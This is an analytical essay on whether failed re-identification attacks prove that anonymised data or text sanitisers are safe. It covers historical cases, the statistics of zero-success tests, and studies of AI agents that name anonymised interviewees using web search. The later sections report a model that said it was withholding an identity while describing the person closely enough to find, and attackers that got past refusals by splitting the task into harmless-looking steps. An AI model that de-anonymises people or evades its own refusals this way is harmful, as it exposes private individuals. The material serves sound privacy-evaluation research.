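Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, contacted Netflix that October about the risk of re-identification. In December a group of subscribers sued. According to Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009), their complaint relied partly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1988 after a Supreme Court nominee's video rentals became public. The lead plaintiff, who sued as Jane Doe, argued that her film history could reveal her sexual orientation, which would threaten her livelihood and her children's peace in their community.

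On 12 March 2010 Netflix announced that it had settled the lawsuit and dropped the second contest. The FTC closed its investigation the same day. Mithal (2010), who signed the closing letter, states that the decision should not be read as a finding that no violation had occurred. The settlement also left open whether the 2006 release had broken the law. Netflix told the agency that it would give any future dataset only to researchers who signed contracts limiting its use.

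The open letter, written three days later, urged Netflix to try again, this time keeping the data on its own computers and letting researchers analyse them through an online system. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, was doubtful, replying in the comments that Narayanan and Shmatikov had needed to find only one way of linking the data to outside sources, while a defender would have the much harder task of preventing every way.

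Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) agree about the difficulty, and argue in a retrospective on their paper that the data holder should carry the burden of proof. They say that anyone who protects a database should have "provable guarantees" and not rely on nobody having found an attack yet. Companies would have to show that nobody can link their anonymised data to individuals, and critics would no longer have to break each new release to prove that somebody can.

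## What does the re-identification record prove about other releases?

Narayanan and Shmatikov demand proof partly because researchers have named people in data that organisations had called anonymous. Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy*, circulated in 2009, had already argued from the same cases that computer scientists can re-identify people in anonymised data with "astonishing ease", and that the law should stop relying on anonymisation. If his claim holds for releases in general, a new text sanitiser deserves suspicion whatever its developer measured. Several specialists in health data think the famous cases prove much less.

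### Was Weld a special case?

Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argues that Weld was easy to identify because he was governor. After Weld collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, news reports gave enough detail for anyone to recognise his record. The voter list alone could not have confirmed the match, because it was incomplete and an unlisted man might have shared his birth date and ZIP code. Barth-Jones calls the belief that attackers have complete lists "the myth of the perfect population register".

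He puts a number on the doubt. About 174 men aged 50 lived in Weld's ZIP code, and the chance that none of the other 173 had his birthday is

(364/365)^173 ≈ 62%.

Barth-Jones treats this as the chance that the voter list identified the right man, but the true chance is higher. No other registered man in the ZIP code shared Weld's birth date, so only an unregistered man could have made the match wrong. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of adults were not on the list, which would be about 61 of the 174. The chance that none of them had Weld's birthday is about 85%. Even if one did, the record would still be Weld's about half the time, so overall the match would be right about 92% of the time.

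Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, also called the incomplete list a "fatal flaw" in their white paper *De-identification Does Work* (2014). Narayanan and Felten reply in *No silver bullet* (2014) that a real attacker would use more than the list. The medical details in a record help to confirm whose it is, and an attacker can look up a governor's birth date elsewhere.

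Both sides accept that public knowledge of Weld's illness could confirm the match, but they disagree about how often an attacker would know as much about anybody else. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney tested this with hospital records from Washington State. She took 81 cases from news stories that mentioned a hospital stay, looked up the people's birth dates and ZIP codes in public records, and found the right hospital record for 35 of them (43%).

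Barth-Jones's explanation makes the Weld case more worrying for text sanitisation. Removing birth dates prevents a match with the voter list, but a clinic note often describes the same events as a newspaper report, so the patient could still be identified.

### Matches in incomplete data

The released data can be incomplete too. *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (Yakowitz, 2011), a law article defending the public release of research data, gives an example with three men who have all seen the same three films. Albert and Bart are in the Netflix data, but Bart rated only one of the films. Carl is not in the data, but he reviews all three on IMDb. Only Albert's record fits Carl's reviews, so the algorithm wrongly matches it to Carl.

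Narayanan and Shmatikov's test with deleted records suggests that mistaking a stranger's record for the target's is uncommon when the attacker knows enough about the target. Three films are probably too few, but a stranger's record is much less likely to match on twenty.

Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye (2019) developed a general way to estimate how likely such mistakes are. Their model learns from a sample how often personal attributes occur together, and uses this to estimate how common a combination is in the whole population. If each of *n* people has the combination with probability *p*, the chance that a match is the right person is

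(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*).

A match is right about 95% of the time when *np* is 0.1, because the combination is rare, and about 20% of the time when *np* is 5. An attacker can therefore estimate how likely a match is to be right without a complete list of the population.

The team estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. In *Anonymous Until It Isn't*, Evans contrasts this figure with the usual assurances about health data. The estimate assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes correctly, and it is not a count of people who have actually been identified. But it weakens the argument that an incomplete dataset protects the people in it. Krčo and colleagues use the same model to score text sanitisers, because an attacker can infer these attributes from prose as well as read them in a table.

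### Two out of 480,189

According to ITIF's *Protecting Data Innovation and Privacy* (2014), a summary of the white paper, Cavoukian and Castro thought the research was mostly sound and blamed commentators for exaggerating it. For example, they noted that researchers had confidently re-identified only two of the 480,189 users in the Netflix data, or 0.0004%. In *De-identification Protocols* (2014), Cavoukian and El Emam likewise calculate the success rate of Sweeney's Washington study over the state's whole dataset of about 600,000 records, which gives 0.0058% instead of 43%.

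These calculations count every record that nobody tried to identify as one that withstood an attack. Narayanan and Shmatikov looked for 50 IMDb users, and Sweeney for 81 patients. Sweeney also looked for one man, Weld, and found him, but the same arithmetic gives that attack a success rate of 1 in 135,000. The 0.0058% is useful to the state as the share of its records exposed by the search for the 81 patients, but the 43% is more relevant to a patient whose accident was in the newspaper.

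Narayanan and Felten compare the Netflix result to a video of someone defeating a car's security system. Nobody would call that system safe just because only one car in a million had been broken into. El Emam and Arbuckle reply in *De-Identification* that a hack works on every copy of a system, while re-identification is probabilistic. They add that curing one patient doesn't show that a drug will cure everyone.

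A text sanitiser with no label for occupations will consistently leave them in patients' notes. But "harbour pilot" may identify a patient where "nurse" would not. One successful attack can therefore reveal a defect that affects every document, without showing how many people the defect exposes.

### Fourteen attacks

The defenders' best evidence is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). The review screened about 1,500 articles for attacks that had re-identified somebody, leaving out studies that only estimated the risk. It found 14 attacks, including those on Weld, AOL and Netflix. Six involved health data.

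Eleven of the 14 reports gave enough information to calculate a success rate. The average was 26% (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%), and for health data it was 34% (0% to 74%). These averages don't mean much, because they combine attackers who wanted to find one person with attackers who wanted to find everyone. The individual rates for health data range from 1 in 135,000, in the Weld case, to 18 out of 20.

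More importantly, only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met a recognised standard, and both had very low success rates. In the US, the standards for health data come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). One of them, Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of information to remove or coarsen. The Massachusetts data would have failed this standard because they had full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, and the Netflix data would have failed because they included dates. Barth-Jones calculates that under Safe Harbor, Weld would have shared his birth year, sex and shortened ZIP code with about 7,300 other men.

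This is a fair objection to Ohm, and it isn't circular, because "properly de-identified" refers mainly to written rules that anyone can check. It is less reassuring about data in general, because Cavoukian and El Emam themselves report that only 3 of the 33 states releasing hospital records met the HIPAA standards in every field.

Two attacks are also very few. In their 2011 review, El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". Yet two of the four authors, El Emam and Arbuckle, later cited the review as showing that good practice "ensures that the risk of re-identification is very small". The 2011 conclusion is the better one. A 2015 correction added that El Emam had founded a de-identification company, Privacy Analytics. That is a reason to read their conclusions with care, though the review lists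 all 14 attacks for readers to check.

None of the six attacks on health data involved clinical text, according to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. The review therefore has no direct evidence about programs that sanitise doctors' notes.

### A test of the legal standard

The US health department commissioned one of the two attacks on standard-compliant data. A team of statisticians took about 15,000 hospital admission records of Hispanic patients, de-identified them under Safe Harbor, and tried to match them to a commercial marketing dataset of 30,000 people. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* reports 20 suspected matches. The hospital system confirmed that two were correct.

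The attack's precision was 10%, and it correctly identified 0.013% of the patients. This is good evidence that Safe Harbor blocks the kind of attack that exposed Weld, although the 0.013% also depends on how many of the patients were in the marketing data.

Sweeney thought the test was too narrow. She told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that it had tried only "the very demographic linkage it was designed to thwart". A health department official replied that HIPAA was never meant to reduce the risk to zero, and said she knew of few re-identifications of data that met its standards.

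In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested whether property records could identify participants in a study of pollutants in 50 Californian homes. The study's records included details such as the number of rooms and the year of construction. One team prepared a version that met the Safe Harbor standard and kept the participants' names secret. A second team bought property-tax records for one neighbourhood for $35 and compared the houses in them with those in the study. It correctly named 8 of the 32 participants there (25%). When the first team replaced birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the number correctly named fell to one.

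The experiment was small, and the attackers had two preliminary rounds with the team that held the answers, which a real attacker would not get. They also failed to name anyone in the other two communities. Still, 25% is nearly 2,000 times the government's 0.013%, under the same legal standard. The rate can vary this much under one standard because it depends on what else is in the records and what the attacker can match them to.

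Other standards have failed in a similar way. In 2022 the computer scientist Aloni Cohen used LinkedIn to name three students in course records from edX, an online-learning platform, although experts had de-identified the records to comply with US education-privacy law. Even Privacy Analytics, El Emam's company, warns that Safe Harbor ensures a low risk only "in very limited circumstances", though it has a commercial interest in selling something more elaborate.

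Part of the dispute is about what it means for de-identification to work. Barth-Jones compares it to seat belts and door locks, which are worth having even though they sometimes fail. Narayanan and Felten take "working" to mean withstanding people who are trying to defeat it. The seat-belt comparison suits a claim about average risk, but it doesn't account for an attacker who looks for weak points.

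### Would anyone bother?

Yakowitz also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the success rate. In 2011 she knew of only one re-identification done for any purpose besides demonstrating a risk, in which journalists linked court files to a database of disciplined doctors. She thinks that people with bad intentions have easier options. They can buy consumer data with names attached, or steal it, as hackers did when they took eight million prescription records in Virginia and demanded a $10 million ransom.

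She also argues that re-identification takes rare skill. When an Illinois newspaper asked the state for cancer records, Sweeney testified that she could name most of the patients using ordinary software. The state's supreme court ruled for the newspaper, reasoning that Sweeney's success depended on her knowledge and experience.

This second argument is weaker now that Li and colleagues' agent has searched the web for interview speakers without a specialist guiding each search. The point about easier options still applies to someone who wants data on thousands of strangers, but it applies much less to an ex-husband or an employer who wants to know about one person and already knows most of what the search requires.

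### Attacks that nobody published

The record doesn't show how often anonymisation fails, because nobody knows how many datasets people have attacked without success. Fourteen successful attacks would be a failure rate of 70% if researchers had attacked 20 datasets in total, but 0.7% if they had attacked 2,000.

The published cases are not a random sample. El Emam and colleagues suspect that researchers avoid datasets that look hard to attack, and that journals are less interested in attacks that mostly fail. They calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a success rate of 10% would be enough to bring the whole confidence interval below their 26% average.

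Other omissions would make the record look too reassuring. Narayanan and Felten say that reviewers regularly reject re-identification papers because the attacks are too simple. People who misuse data also have good reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues mention an unconfirmed story about a banker who looked for his borrowers in a cancer registry. There is no good way to tell which kind of omission matters more.

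Newer surveys don't solve this problem. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* covers the literature up to November 2024 but gives preference to verified attacks. That preference makes sense for studying how attacks work, but it means the survey can't show how often they fail.

### What carries over to a tested sanitiser

A single counterexample is enough to disprove a rule, however unusual it is. The record therefore does establish that removing a list of identifying fields can leave people identifiable. It also shows where the missing information tends to come from:

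| Data | Protection | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts insurance records | No names | Voter list, news reports |
| AOL searches | Numbers in place of names | A town and surnames in the searches |
| Netflix ratings | No names, some ratings altered | Ratings on IMDb |
| Washington hospital records | No names or addresses | News stories, public records |
| Californian household study (never released) | Safe Harbor | Property-tax records |

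In every case except AOL's, the information that made re-identification possible came from outside the released data. Netflix had considered that a subscriber might know her own ratings, but apparently not that she might have published some of them under her own name. A developer can make the same mistake by testing a sanitiser only against attackers who have just the cleaned text.

However, the four real releases are only partly comparable to a tested sanitiser. The accounts of them don't mention anyone attacking the data beforehand. The organisations relied on a rule or on their own judgement, so a developer who has run attacks without success has evidence they lacked.

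The closest precedent for a zero success rate in a test attack is the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health from insurance claims. El Emam's team de-identified the claims and estimated a 0.84% chance of re-identifying a patient. The sponsor then hired Narayanan to attack the data before release. According to El Emam and Arbuckle, he re-identified no one, and the sponsor went ahead because of that result. They suggest that he "made the empirical case for sound de-identification".

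Narayanan thought El Emam's team had done as well as anyone could for a public release, but he did not accept its 0.84% figure. The team had assumed that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's diagnoses. Narayanan assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and found that up to 12.5% of patients could be at risk. El Emam and Arbuckle object that this figure requires an attacker who knows seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, which few patients know themselves. That seems a lot for a neighbour to know, though perhaps not for an insurer.

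The failed attack could not settle the disagreement, because its failure depended on what Narayanan had to work with. He and Felten say that no large public database of hospital visits seemed to be available for matching "at the present time". In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) note that released data become more vulnerable as other datasets appear and methods improve, and that nobody can take the data back. The sponsor was also protected by terms of use that everyone who received the claims had to accept. El Emam and Arbuckle believe these terms would be enforceable against an acquaintance in the US or Canada who deliberately re-identified a patient.

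## What does zero successes in n trials rule out?

Narayanan's failed attack on the Heritage claims was one expert's attempt with the data he could find. Developers of text sanitisers often report hundreds of attempts, and hundreds of failures put an upper limit on how often the same attack could work on similar records.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, that the trials are independent, and that the judge misses no successes. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, a test rules out any *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest *p* left satisfies

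(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *n* is more than about 30, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on *p* | Successes in a million releases at that rate |
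|---:|---:|---:|
| 53 | 5.5% | 55,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, because some of the series were very small.

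The bound is the highest attack success rate that is reasonably consistent with the test result. It isn't an estimate of the true rate *p*, which may be zero. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that *p* is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what else we know about the sanitiser.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) split the permitted error between a lower and an upper bound, which at the 95% level turns 3/*n* into about 3.7/*n*. They also sampled one model's answers to a single prompt at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words), and found no harmful answers at the lower temperature and four at the higher one. A bound calculated from the answers at the lower temperature would not apply to the higher one.

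When false values replaced the details, Jathanna's attacker recovered none of the 196 values. If the values count as independent, this gives an upper bound of 1.5% per value, almost the same as the 1.53% (three values) that the attacker recovered when blanks replaced the details. If false values and blanks were equally hard to undo, all three recoveries would still have fallen among the blanks about one time in eight, so the trial is weak evidence that false values are safer. Jathanna's argument that a randomly drawn false value carries no information about the true one is a much better reason to think so.

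### From a test to a million releases

With a bound of 0.06%, a hospital that releases a million notes could still expose about 600 patients. At that rate, the chance of at least one success reaches 95% after 5,000 releases, the same number as in the test. To lower the bound to one expected success per million releases, with the same confidence, a developer needs about three million attacks, all of them unsuccessful.

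In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from small tests of chatbots. They measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when a single try would probably have produced none, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. Using 100 to 1,000 test queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and about a third were too low.

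A sanitiser's developer could do something similar by recording the probability an attacking model assigns to the right name, so that near misses count. The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is risky when the queries come from attackers.

An attacker may also make many attempts on one person, and the risk then depends on whether the attacker loses progress after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must complete four steps in order and has failed ten times at each in testing. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, then with 97.5% confidence it could make 169 further attempts at single steps before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. That number falls to 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

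Re-identification is closer to the second case. Someone who has worked out that Ruth Alder's note comes from Port Averill still knows this after a search for her name fails.

### Twenty attacks on fifty records

Suppose a developer runs 20 attacks on each of 50 records and reports no successes in 1,000 trials. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, but it assumes that the trials are independent, and these are not. If a record contains nothing identifying, all 20 attacks on it will fail, and the last few failures add almost no information.

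Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which measures how much clustering reduces the information in a sample. With *m* trials per record, the effective number of trials is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. In this example each record is a cluster. The developer has 1,000 effective trials if ρ is 0, but only 50 if ρ is 1, because every attack on a record then has the same outcome.

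| ρ | Effective trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.258 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

The correlation of 0.258 comes from *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and the correlation made those 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones.

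The two middle bounds are rough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that the design effect corrects a variance and is only a heuristic for a run of zeros. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between clusters. For the 50 records with ρ = 0.258, that model gives a bound of about 0.9% instead of 1.8%.

A test with no successes can't measure ρ, because its outcomes don't vary. The developer could estimate ρ by running the same attacks on a leakier version of the records, although ρ might differ there. The cautious choice is to count only the 50 records and report 5.8%.

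Counting trials is harder still when an attacker learns from earlier probes. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the results so far, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different expert or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

### When the average hides a few people

Even a test on 5,000 independent records limits only the average risk. Among a million patients, an average risk of 0.06% could mean that each patient faces a 0.06% risk, or that an attacker can always identify 600 of them and never the rest. A test that tries each record once cannot distinguish these cases.

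Suppose only 100 of the million patients are always identifiable, perhaps because they have rare jobs. By Kaur's figures, a random test of 5,000 records would miss all of them 61% of the time, and a test of 520 would miss all of them 95% of the time. Adding thousands of nurses' notes to the test would lower the bound on the attack success rate without reducing Ruth Alder's risk of being identified.

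Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person's record is in a dataset and nothing about anyone else. On a large enough dataset, it passes any test that averages over everyone, although it gives that person no privacy.

They found a similar gap in a real image classifier, using an attack that tried to tell which images the model had trained on. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the attack detected about 4% of the training images overall, but it detected the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. They therefore recommend testing on records that resemble the most vulnerable ones.

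For clinic notes, that would mean patients who have unusual jobs or whose accidents were reported in newspapers. Li and colleagues chose their 53 interviews in much the same way, but zero successes in 53 attempts still leaves an upper bound of 5.5% on the success rate.

### Ten failed attacks

These bounds apply only to attacks the developer has already tried. To say anything about untried attacks, the developer has to count attacks instead of records. If ten attacks fail on every record, *n* is 10, and up to 26% of all attacks could still succeed. If 26% did, an attacker who tried ten at random would have a 95% chance of finding one that works.

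Even the 26% holds only if the developer drew the ten attacks at random from all those the threat model allows. Nobody has a list of all those attacks. Developers choose attacks that they know about and have the resources to run, and these attacks may share a weakness, such as the lack of a search engine.

No such bound applies unless the tested cases are drawn at random. Kaur makes this argument about test prompts, but it also applies to attacks. Attacks might succeed only in cases that the test almost never samples but that make up nearly all cases after release. Zero successes in the test would then be compatible with almost any success rate in practice.

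A bound for one attacker doesn't apply to another. Li and colleagues recorded zero successes with Gemini-3-Flash, which gives an upper bound of 5.5%, but GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 11% of the same texts. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) accordingly limits its statistical guarantees about re-identification from released texts to a "declared family of attackers".

### How much should a zero change anyone's mind?

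A reader can still use a zero as evidence without a random sample of attacks, but has to judge how likely the attacks were to find a problem. Call a sanitiser sound if no attacker within the threat model can succeed against it, which is the strictest form of claim (c). Suppose the reader starts with a 50% belief that the sanitiser is sound. If it is, the chosen attacks will certainly fail. If it isn't, suppose they still have an 80% chance of failing, because the developer may have picked the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sanitiser is sound, given the zero, is

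0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

The zero has raised the reader's belief by only six percentage points. A reader who started at 10% would move to 12%, and one who started at 90% would move to 92%. The result depends heavily on how often the attacks would miss a real weakness:

| Chance that the attacks fail if the sanitiser is unsound | Belief that it is sound after a zero, starting from 50% |
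|---:|---:|
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

Software engineers have studied the same quantity under the name testability. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, describe it as how likely a faulty program is to reveal itself by failing when somebody tests it. In the example above, the equivalent figure is 20%.

Running the same attacks on more records can reveal a rare weakness if at least one of the attacks can exploit it. If none can, a developer can make a zero success rate more informative only by adding attacks that work differently, including adaptive ones, or by giving the attackers more auxiliary information.

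Kaur recommends using a positive control to measure how often the attacks miss. This means running the same procedure on a system known to have the problem, such as an older version of the sanitiser with a known leak. Suppose the attacks find that leak nine times in ten. If an unknown weakness would be just as easy to find, a zero raises the reader's belief that the sanitiser has no such weakness from 50% to 91%. The assumption that it would be as easy to find is generous, because the developer already understands the known leak. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

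The starting belief, or prior, is also open to dispute. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) points out that even priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. After 100 trials with no successes, for instance, a uniform prior gives an expected success rate of 1.0%, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives 0.5%. The paper recommends using all the information available and being candid about it. For a sanitiser, that would include how it works and how similar ones have failed.

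### What software engineers learned from failure-free testing

The same arithmetic applies to testing aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this standard would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers would therefore wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

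Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, they calculated that after a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. If we count trials instead of hours, a sanitiser that has withstood 5,000 attacks would have about a 0.5% chance of no successful attacks in a million releases. This calculation is pessimistic because it ignores the possibility that a system has no faults.

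An observer with good reason to trust the design can expect more, but Littlewood and Strigini show that much of the confidence must then come from that trust. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

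Developers of sanitisers have an easier task in one respect. One successful attack in a million releases is a much looser target than one failure in a billion flights, and they don't have to test in real time. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. They estimate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. Three million automated attacks on a sanitiser may be expensive, but they would take far less than a million years.

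Littlewood and Strigini also describe problems that faster testing does not solve. A repair can introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program. A developer who patches a sanitiser after each successful attack should therefore count only the trials run on the final version, preferably on records not used for the patching.

The test cases must also be statistically representative of real use, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Representative cases are harder to obtain for a sanitiser than for an autopilot. Aircraft meet gusts of wind by chance, so engineers can sample flight conditions and expect future flights to be similar. An attacker who has read how a sanitiser works can search a million released notes for the kind it handles badly, and the success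 rate on those notes may differ greatly from the average in the test.

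## Can an attack succeed without being counted?

The rule of three assumes that the judge recognises every successful attack. But an attacking model may identify the right person and not output the name, or give a correct answer that the scoring rule doesn't count. The trial is then recorded as a failure, even though the sanitised text revealed who the person was.

### Zero names from unsanitised text

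*AgentDoxx* has the clearest example. Jianing Wen and Tianshi Li, who both worked on AURA, first attacked 1,250 real interviews and found 43 matches that held up under repeated checks. They could not tell how many were right, because the dataset doesn't include the interviewees' names. So they generated 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each drawing on public facts about a real person who had taken questions on a Reddit forum. They removed names from the interviews and kept the forum out of the attackers' search results.

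Wen and Li tested 15 attacker configurations, each a model with particular settings for reasoning and web search. The five best correctly named 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviewees. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% using only what they had learned in training. For attackers with web search, the main difficulty was finding the name. When it appeared anywhere in their search results, they answered correctly 91.2% of the time. Their stated confidence also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. For the six strongest configurations with search, precision was 18% to 45% over all answers and 89% to 97% over the confident ones.

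To test defences, Wen and Li reran 12 of the configurations on 143 interviews that at least one attacker had already identified. One defence left the interviews unchanged and added an instruction to the attacking model's system prompt, telling it not to identify anyone.

With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody in 143 interviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro named four people, all incorrectly. Both therefore had an attack success rate of zero, for which the upper bound would be about 2% by the rule of three. Without the instruction, Terra identified 95.1% of the same interviews and Gemini 96.5%.

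Nobody had sanitised the interviews. The instruction restrained only the attacker's model, and a real attacker would leave it out. Some models did not follow it. With the instruction, Llama 4 Maverick still named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%.

Gemini and Terra both scored zero, but the interviewee's name appeared in Gemini's search results for 62% of the interviews and in Terra's for 18%. A name in the results is not an identification, but attackers that found the name in the main experiment usually went on to identify the interviewee. Gemini seems mostly to have withheld what it found, while Terra more often failed to find the name.

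Across all 12 configurations, the models declined to name anyone 989 times. In 37% of these cases, the right name was already in the model's search results, and in 58% the answer still described the person. One model wrote that it was withholding the identity, then gave a description that a reader could paste into a search engine. It described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named the two institutions where the fellow worked.

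A refusal is better treated as a missing trial than as a failed attack. With refusals excluded, Terra's test has no trials and Gemini's has four, which gives an upper bound of 53% on Gemini's attack success rate. Even this bound is doubtful, because a model may be most likely to refuse when it has identified someone.

Attackers can also avoid refusals by rewording the task. In their study of the real interviews, Wen and Li split the attack into harmless-looking steps, such as searching for published work that matched a description, without asking who the interviewee was. This found 27 of the 43 matches. In the tests of AURA, Li and colleagues observed no refusals, so refusals don't explain why Gemini-3-Flash identified no one in the rewritten interviews.

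### What changing the text did

The other defences in *AgentDoxx* did change the interviews. These are the shares of the 143 that attackers identified:

| Defence | Mean of 12 attackers | Weakest attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75.1% | 11.2% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar entities masked | 62.0% | 5.6% | 85.3% |
| Entities masked, then text paraphrased | 45.9% | 4.9% | 65.7% |
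| Identifying passages paraphrased | 48.4% | 4.2% | 72.7% |
| Identifying passages redacted | 35.1% | 3.5% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 5.6% | 56.6% |
| Text unchanged, attacker told to protect privacy | 21.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |

The instruction has the best mean result of any defence in the table, although it is the only one that leaves every identifying detail in place.

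Entity masking with Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3 alone reached 85.3% (122 people), so the combined figure may be somewhat higher. On the same masked text, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 5.6% (8 people) without web search and 26.6% with it.

The 85.3% does not apply to interviews in general, because Wen and Li drew the 143 interviews from those that attackers had already identified. At least one attacker had succeeded on 506 of the full set of 822.

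A small model trained on records of earlier attacks, including what the attackers had searched for, marked passages as identifying. Redacting those passages worked much better than masking entities but removed more text, 2.64% of the characters. False details did about as well on average and stopped every attacker on 44 interviews, but at least one attacker identified the other 99. Some attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and dismissed them as transcription errors.

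### When the judge misses successes

Even if the attacker answers freely, the judge may not recognise a success. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the attack success rate that a test will report on average. If the true rate is *p*, the judge detects a share *s* of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes, the expected rate is

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the judge raises no false alarms, so that *f* is zero. The test then counts successes at the rate *sp*. Zero counted successes in *n* trials puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on that rate, so the bound on the true rate is

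*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*).

If *f* is above zero, a count of zero becomes even less likely for any given *p*, and the bound still holds. For 1,000 independent trials with no counted successes, it works out as follows:

| Share of real successes the judge detects (*s*) | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0 | None |

In the last row, the test would report zero even if every attack had succeeded, and running a million trials would make no difference.

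Something similar happened in tests of an automated system for ordering food and drink. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic check for test conversations that had gone wrong. It flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, a language model had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check was based only on crashes and a few fixed rules and never used those notes.

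The Rogan–Gladen estimator is usually used to correct a measured rate for an imperfect judge. If the judge raises no false alarms, the estimator divides the measured rate by the judge's sensitivity, *s*. This is useful for a measured rate of 10%, but a rate of zero stays zero for any positive *s*. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without independent evidence, such as human review.

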